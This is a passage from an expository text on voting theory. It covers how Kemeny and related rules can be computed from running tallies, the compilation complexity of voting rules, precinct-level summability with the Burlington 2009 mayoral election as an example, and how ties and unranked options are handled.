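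BOLT is less reliable when voters disagree a lot. In simulations, it found the best ranking 99 per cent of the time with 50 options and fairly similar voters, but only 7 per cent of the time with 100 options and nearly random voters. Romano and colleagues explain that many rankings are almost equally good in the second case, so missing the best one adds very little to the total distance.

A ranking whose total is only slightly above the minimum may still not be close to the best ranking. In Peters's block, even the two best rankings put every option in a different place.

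## Running totals for a small number of options

Kemeny's method needs only the pairwise tally, so a committee whose members send in their rankings over several days can add each ranking to a few running counts and then discard it. The counts it has to keep depend on the distance it uses and on what else it wants to find out.

### Four ways to summarize rankings

Each new strict ranking changes the four most common summaries as follows:

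| Summary | Numbers to keep | Change when a ranking arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Borda scores | m | Add m − 1 to the first option's score, m − 2 to the second's, and so on |
| Pairwise tally | m(m−1)/2 | For each pair, add 1 if the alphabetically earlier option is higher |
| Position tally | m² | For each option, add 1 to the count for its place |
| Full tally | m! | Add 1 to the count for that ranking |

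One number per pair is enough for the pairwise tally if nobody submits ties and the committee also counts the voters. If three of five voters prefer A to B, the other two must prefer B to A. The size of each summary depends on the number of options:

| Summary | 3 options | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda scores | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Pairwise tally | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 28 | 45 |
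| Position tally | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Full tally, strict rankings | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 40,320 | 3,628,800 |
| Full tally, ties allowed | 13 | 75 | 541 | 4,683 | 545,835 | 102,247,563 |

With three options, the 13 rankings in the last row are the six strict ones, six that tie two options, and one that ties all three. The position tally for three options has more numbers than the full tally of strict rankings, but some are redundant, because each option's counts add up to the number of voters, and so do each place's counts. Given the number of voters, (m−1)² counts determine the rest, so 4 are enough for three options and 81 for ten.

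The Borda scores give the Borda order. Together with the number of voters, they also give Kendall's W and the total squared displacement of any group ranking. The pairwise tally gives the total swap distance of any group ranking and the mean swap distance between voters. It also works if pairs of options have unequal weights, because one can multiply each pair's count by its weight. The position tally gives the total footrule of any group ranking and the costs for the assignment method. It also works for footrules with unequal place weights, including the one equivalent to rank-biased overlap.

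The pairwise tally and the position tally each determine the Borda scores, but neither determines the other. Two voters with ABC and CBA produce the same pairwise tally as two voters with BAC and CAB, since each pair of options splits one to one. But the first two voters put B second and the other two put A second, so the footrule gives different median rankings. Three voters with ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same position tally as three voters with ACB, BAC and CBA, because each option appears once in each place. But their pairwise tallies differ, since two of the first three voters prefer A to B and only one of the other three does.

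The full tally is enough to compute any measure that ignores who submitted which ranking. It is also the easiest to update, because each ballot requires only one addition.

### Adding a sixth voter

Suppose a sixth voter with the ranking CBA joins the three voters for ABC and the two for BCA:

| Pair | After five voters | After six voters |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 3 to 3 |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | 3 to 3 |
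| B against C | 5 to 0 | 5 to 1 |

With five voters, ABC had the smallest total swap distance, 4. With six, the voters split three to three between A and B and between A and C, while five prefer B to C and one prefers C to B. The three rankings that put B above C (ABC, BAC and BCA) now tie at 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and the other three each have a total of 3 + 3 + 5 = 11.

The Borda scores change from 6, 7 and 2 to 6, 8 and 4, so the Borda order is still BAC. Under the footrule, the total for ABC rises from 8 to 12, but ABC remains the median ranking because BAC and BCA both have totals of 14.

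If a voter changes their mind, the committee can subtract the old ranking from the totals and add the new one. This requires knowing the old ranking, so it makes sense to keep the ballots until the deadline for changes has passed.

### One total for every possible ranking

Another approach is to keep a running total distance for each possible group ranking. When a ballot arrives, the committee adds that ballot's distance from each ranking to the ranking's total. For the sixth voter, this gives:

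| Group ranking | Total before | Distance from CBA | Total after | Total of squared distances after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| BAC | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| BCA | 6 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| ACB | 9 | 2 | 11 | 25 |
| CAB | 10 | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| CBA | 11 | 0 | 11 | 29 |

The approach works for any distance, squared or not. The last column shows that the squared Kemeny rule selects only BAC, although three rankings tie under the usual Kemeny rule.

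The drawback is that m options require m! totals, and almost all of them change with every ballot. Five options require only 120 totals, but ten require more than 3.6 million.

The full tally has as many numbers as the running totals, but it needs only one addition per ballot and lets the committee choose a distance later. With running totals, the committee must choose the distance in advance, so they are mainly useful to someone who wants to see the leading ranking after every ballot.

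For the swap distance, most of the totals are redundant. ABC and BAC differ only in the order of A and B, so the difference between their totals is A's margin over B. The totals of two opposite rankings add up to the number of voters times the number of pairs, which is 18 in the table. Totals of squared distances do not have this redundancy with three options. The six totals determine how many voters submitted each ranking, so anything that yields all six contains the full tally.

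Comparing rankings with a single reference ranking requires only one running total. For example, a department might want to know how far this year's reviewers' rankings are, on average, from last year's final order. It can add up the distances as the reviews arrive and divide by the number of reviewers. That total will not help if the department later wants to compare the reviewers' rankings with a different one.

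### The fewest bits that preserve the winner

In *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues (2009) asked how much one can compress the votes already received and still find the winner after more votes arrive. They defined the compilation complexity of a voting rule as the smallest number of bits that is always enough to do this.

Two sets of votes are equivalent if adding the same further votes to both always produces the same winner. Equivalent sets can share a code, but any other two sets need different codes because some further votes would give them different winners. If there are g classes of equivalent sets, the compilation complexity is log₂ g bits, rounded up. For example, when 100 people have voted by majority between two options, A and B, only the number who chose A matters. That number has 101 possible values, so 7 bits are enough.

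Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that, for any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner, the summary has to determine the whole pairwise tally. Suppose five voters prefer A to B by either 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, and the summary is the same in both cases. Six more voters then arrive, two ranking the options ABC and four ranking them BAC. A now beats B by 6 to 5 in the first case and loses to B by 6 to 5 in the second. The six newcomers are a majority and all rank A and B above C, so whichever of A and B beats the other is the Condorcet winner. Because the summary is the same in both cases, it would give the wrong winner in one of them.

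The Kemeny ranking always starts with the Condorcet winner if there is one, so Kemeny's method needs the pairwise tally. The tally also determines the rest of the ranking, so the method needs no other information.

A list of who beats whom is not enough to update the result as votes arrive, even for a rule such as Copeland's, which only counts pairwise wins. Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet (2026) show why in *Voting Compilation Revisited*. Suppose the list records only that A is ahead of B, and two more voters arrive who prefer B. If A's lead was 2 to 1, B now wins by 3 to 2, but if it was 3 to 0, A still wins by 3 to 2.

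In July 2026 they presented a more general result, that no voting rule has majority outcomes as its smallest sufficient summary. It must be possible to work out a combined group's smallest summary from the summaries of its parts, and the majority outcomes of the parts don't always determine those of the whole group. A rule that ignores the votes needs less information than the majority outcomes, and a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one needs more.

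They also identify rules at both extremes. Choosing the first option of the most common ranking requires the full tally. Another rule gives the options a fixed order of priority and picks the highest-priority option that at least one voter ranks first. This rule requires remembering only the current winner, since a new ballot can change the result only by ranking a higher-priority option first.

A method that uses the swap distance may need more information than the pairwise tally. Dodgson's method counts the swaps needed to make an option the Condorcet winner, and that number depends on how many other options stand between two options on each ballot. *Voting Compilation Revisited* gives a summary that is sufficient for Dodgson's method. For any two options and any set of others, it counts the voters who rank that whole set between the two. The paper conjectures that no smaller summary is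 sufficient, but does not prove it.

### When it is cheaper to list the ballots

Ten options and 1,000 voters require the following numbers of bits if every entry has a fixed length:

| Summary | Entries | Bits per entry | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda scores | 9 | 14 | 126 |
| Pairwise tally | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| Position tally | 81 | 10 | 810 |
| List of all ballots | 1,000 | 22 | 22,000 |
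| Full tally | 3,628,800 | 10 | 36,288,000 |

Nine Borda scores are enough because all ten add up to a known total. A ballot takes 22 bits, enough to give each of the 3,628,800 possible rankings its own number. The full tally is much longer than the list because it has a counter for every ranking, and at least 3,627,800 of those counters are zero.

A list grows in proportion to the number of voters, while doubling the number of voters adds only about one bit to each counter in a tally. The list therefore becomes longer than the full tally once there are roughly as many voters as possible rankings. With five options and 120 voters, the list and the tally each take 840 bits.

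The list and the full tally both still waste space. The list records the order in which the ballots arrived, which does not affect the result, and the full tally reserves seven bits for each count, though most counts are 0, 1 or 2. A formula from Chevaleyre and colleagues for the number of different full tallies implies that 235 bits would be enough. In practice, a simple compromise is to record only the submitted rankings, with a count for each.

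For very small groups, a list of the ballots can take even less space than the pairwise tally. With ten options and six voters, the ballots take 132 bits and the tally takes 135. With a seventh voter, the ballots take 154 bits and the tally still takes 135. The tally is inefficient for a few voters because its counts constrain one another. If two of three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to C, at least one must prefer A to C, so a counter for A over C that allows for zero wastes space.

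In *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Xia and Conitzer (2010) found a small error in the 2009 proof that rules respecting Condorcet winners need about m² log n bits. Their corrected lower bound is informative only when there are enough voters relative to the number of options.

They also show how to save space when the number of remaining voters is known. Suppose that only first places count, A has ten votes, B has three, and four people have yet to vote. B cannot catch up, so storing the lead as five instead of seven does not change the winner. Under Copeland's method, any pairwise margin can be reduced in the same way if too few voters remain to overturn it.

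That shortcut can change the result under Kemeny's method, which compares the sizes of margins. In the nine-voter cycle, A beats B by 3, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1. With no voters left to count, the shortcut would reduce every margin to 1 and turn a clear result, ABC, into a three-way tie.

### Adding up results from polling stations

Tallies from different places can be added together. If one polling station reports 3 to 0 for A over B and another reports 0 to 2, the combined result is 3 to 2. Borda scores, position tallies and full tallies can be added in the same way.

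This makes a count easier to check. Chevaleyre and colleagues describe an election in which each party sends someone to watch the count at a polling station, the station publishes its totals, and anyone can add them up. If the rule requires the number of voters who submitted each possible ranking, publishing local results becomes impractical, and voters may be reluctant to accept a rule whose outcome they cannot check.

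Stations could publish the ballots without the voters' names, but Karia and Lang (2024), in *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate for Multi-Winner Voting Rules*, warn that this could reveal too much information and take up too much space. A ranking of ten candidates can be distinctive enough to identify a voter. Someone who had bribed a voter could ask for an unusual order of the minor candidates and then look for it in the published list. Publishing only totals makes this much harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to trace. Xia and Conitzer point out that discarding the ballots protects privacy but requires a lot of trust in whoever counted them.

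Electowiki's *Summability criterion* gives a formal test for whether local counting is practical. The stations' summaries must add up, in any order, to a summary that determines the result. The size of this summary must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of options, times the logarithm of the number of voters. Borda scores, pairwise tallies and position tallies pass, but the full tally fails because m! grows faster than any fixed power of m.

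The 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, shows how much a pairwise tally can reveal. Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The Failure of Instant Runoff Voting*, compiled these totals for the four main candidates from the city's ballot files, and notes that adding up each precinct's subtotals would give the same figures:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | 4,064 to 3,476 |
| Montroll against Wright | 4,597 to 3,664 |
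| Montroll against Smith | 4,570 to 2,997 |
| Kiss against Wright | 4,313 to 4,061 |
| Kiss against Smith | 3,944 to 3,576 |
| Wright against Smith | 3,971 to 3,793 |

The majorities form no cycle, so the Kemeny ranking of these four is Montroll, Kiss, Wright, Smith. Many voters left candidates unranked, so the two numbers for a pair do not add up to the number of ballots, and each precinct has to report both.

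Kiss won the election because Burlington used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next choices. When three candidates remained, Montroll had 2,554 votes, Kiss had 2,981 and Wright had 3,294, so Montroll was eliminated before the final round.

Instant-runoff voting is much harder to count locally, because the transfers that matter in a precinct depend on who has been eliminated across the whole city. Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that, to allow for any further votes, the summary must determine how many voters rank each candidate first within every possible set of remaining candidates. The number of sets doubles with each added candidate.

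*Precinct Summability*, a handout on the Vermont legislature's website, gives higher figures for instant-runoff voting, because it counts all the different ballots that people could cast if they may stop ranking early:

| Candidates | First places only | Pairwise tally, both directions | Every set of two or more | Different ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 40 |
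| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 205 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 1,236 |

The handout therefore overstates the problem for four or more candidates, although 186 counts per precinct is still a lot to publish and check. With ten candidates, there are 5,110. The counts for sets of two are the pairwise tally, so a precinct that published enough for instant-runoff voting would also have published enough for Kemeny's method. The full set of counts can also be used for Baldiga and Green's distance, which depends on how many voters would pick each option from each menu.

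Precincts can also count instant-runoff votes one round at a time. Each precinct sends its first-place totals, learns which candidate is eliminated, and sends new totals for those who remain. Electowiki concludes that this requires more data than other methods, but with ten candidates a precinct sends at most 54 numbers (10, then 9, and so on down to 2), compared with 90 for a pairwise tally in both directions. The more serious problem is that precincts have to wait for one another. If late ballots change who is eliminated in an early round, every precinct has to recount the later rounds, whereas with a pairwise tally, precincts only have to add the late ballots.

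Being able to add local totals makes a result easier to verify, but it does not show that the method chose the right winner. Supporters of instant-runoff voting can reasonably accept a central count if they think first choices should carry extra weight.

### Ties and blanks

When ties are allowed, a voter can rank a pair of options in three ways, so one number per pair is no longer enough, and Emond and Mason's combined input matrix stores two. For options X and Y, the entry c_XY is the number of voters who rank X above Y or level with it, minus the number who rank X below Y. The entry c_YX is the same with X and Y exchanged. A ballot that puts X above Y adds 1 to c_XY and subtracts 1 from c_YX, while a tie adds 1 to both. For m options, the matrix has m(m−1) entries, or 90 with ten options.

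The two entries contain all the information needed for the Kemeny distance. Half their sum is the number of voters who tie the pair, and half their difference is X's margin over Y. Ranking X above Y instead of tying them changes the group ranking's total distance by c_YX/2. The earlier test for leaving a pair tied is therefore that both entries are positive.

For the original five voters, c_AB is 1 and c_BA is −1, so A belongs above B. Suppose two more voters submit (AB)C. Each tie adds 1 to both entries, so they become 3 and 1. The group ranking changes from ABC to (AB)C because the total distance is now 4.5 for (AB)C and 5 for ABC. If only one of the two had voted, c_BA would be 0, and ABC and (AB)C would have the same total distance.

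Romano and colleagues use this matrix for all their methods, including the one that fixes the number of tied groups in advance. As with the pairwise tally, the number of voters does not affect the search time. The matrix also works when voters have unequal weights, because each ballot can add its voter's weight instead of 1.

The committee needs to decide how to treat unranked options before it discards the ballots, because each treatment adds different pairs to the matrix. Unranked options can be treated as not judged, tied for last place, or last in no known order.

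Romano and colleagues show how to switch between the two treatments that put unranked options last. The switch also requires the number of voters who ranked neither option in each pair. Adding that number to both of the pair's entries changes the treatment of unranked options from "in no known order" to "tied".

A committee that wants to leave all three treatments open needs to distinguish six cases for each pair of options: a voter ranked X higher, ranked Y higher, tied them, ranked only X, ranked only Y, or ranked neither. If the number of voters is known, five counts per pair are enough, because the sixth follows from the total. Ten options therefore require 225 counts, which is still a small table, and the committee can use it to check whether its result depends on how it interprets blanks.

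### What the pairwise tally cannot recover

A pairwise tally does not show how far the group ranking is from the voter who disagrees with it most. The split group of six voters (three for ABC and three for CBA) and the varied group (one for each ranking) have the same tally. Yet BAC is within two swaps of everyone in the split group, while any ranking the committee adopts for the varied group is the reverse of some member's ranking, three swaps away. A committee that wants to minimize the largest distance to any member therefore cannot work from the pairwise tally.

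The tally does give a lower limit on the distance from a ranking to the voter farthest from it. In both groups, the total swap distance of every ranking is 9, so the average distance is 1.5. Distances between strict rankings are whole numbers, so at least one voter must be two or more swaps away from any given ranking.

The tally also doesn't show the split group's two blocs. To sort voters by their nearest centre, as Duchin and Tapp do, the committee needs the full tally or the equivalent list of submitted rankings and their counts. To show which bloc each person belongs to, it also needs a record of who submitted each ranking.

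The full tally has only 120 numbers for five options and 720 for six, so a committee gains little by storing less, unless privacy is a concern. For ten options, a list of the submitted rankings is usually the practical choice.

If the committee has to discard the ballots but knows in advance which ranking it will compare them with, it can count how many ballots lie at each swap distance from that ranking. With ten options, this takes 46 counts, for distances from 0 to 45. The committee can use these counts to calculate the largest distance, the average distance and the sum of the squared distances, and it can correct the counts if someone withdraws a ballot. If it records only the largest distance, it needs to store just one number, but it can't recover the next largest distance if the voter with the largest one withdraws.
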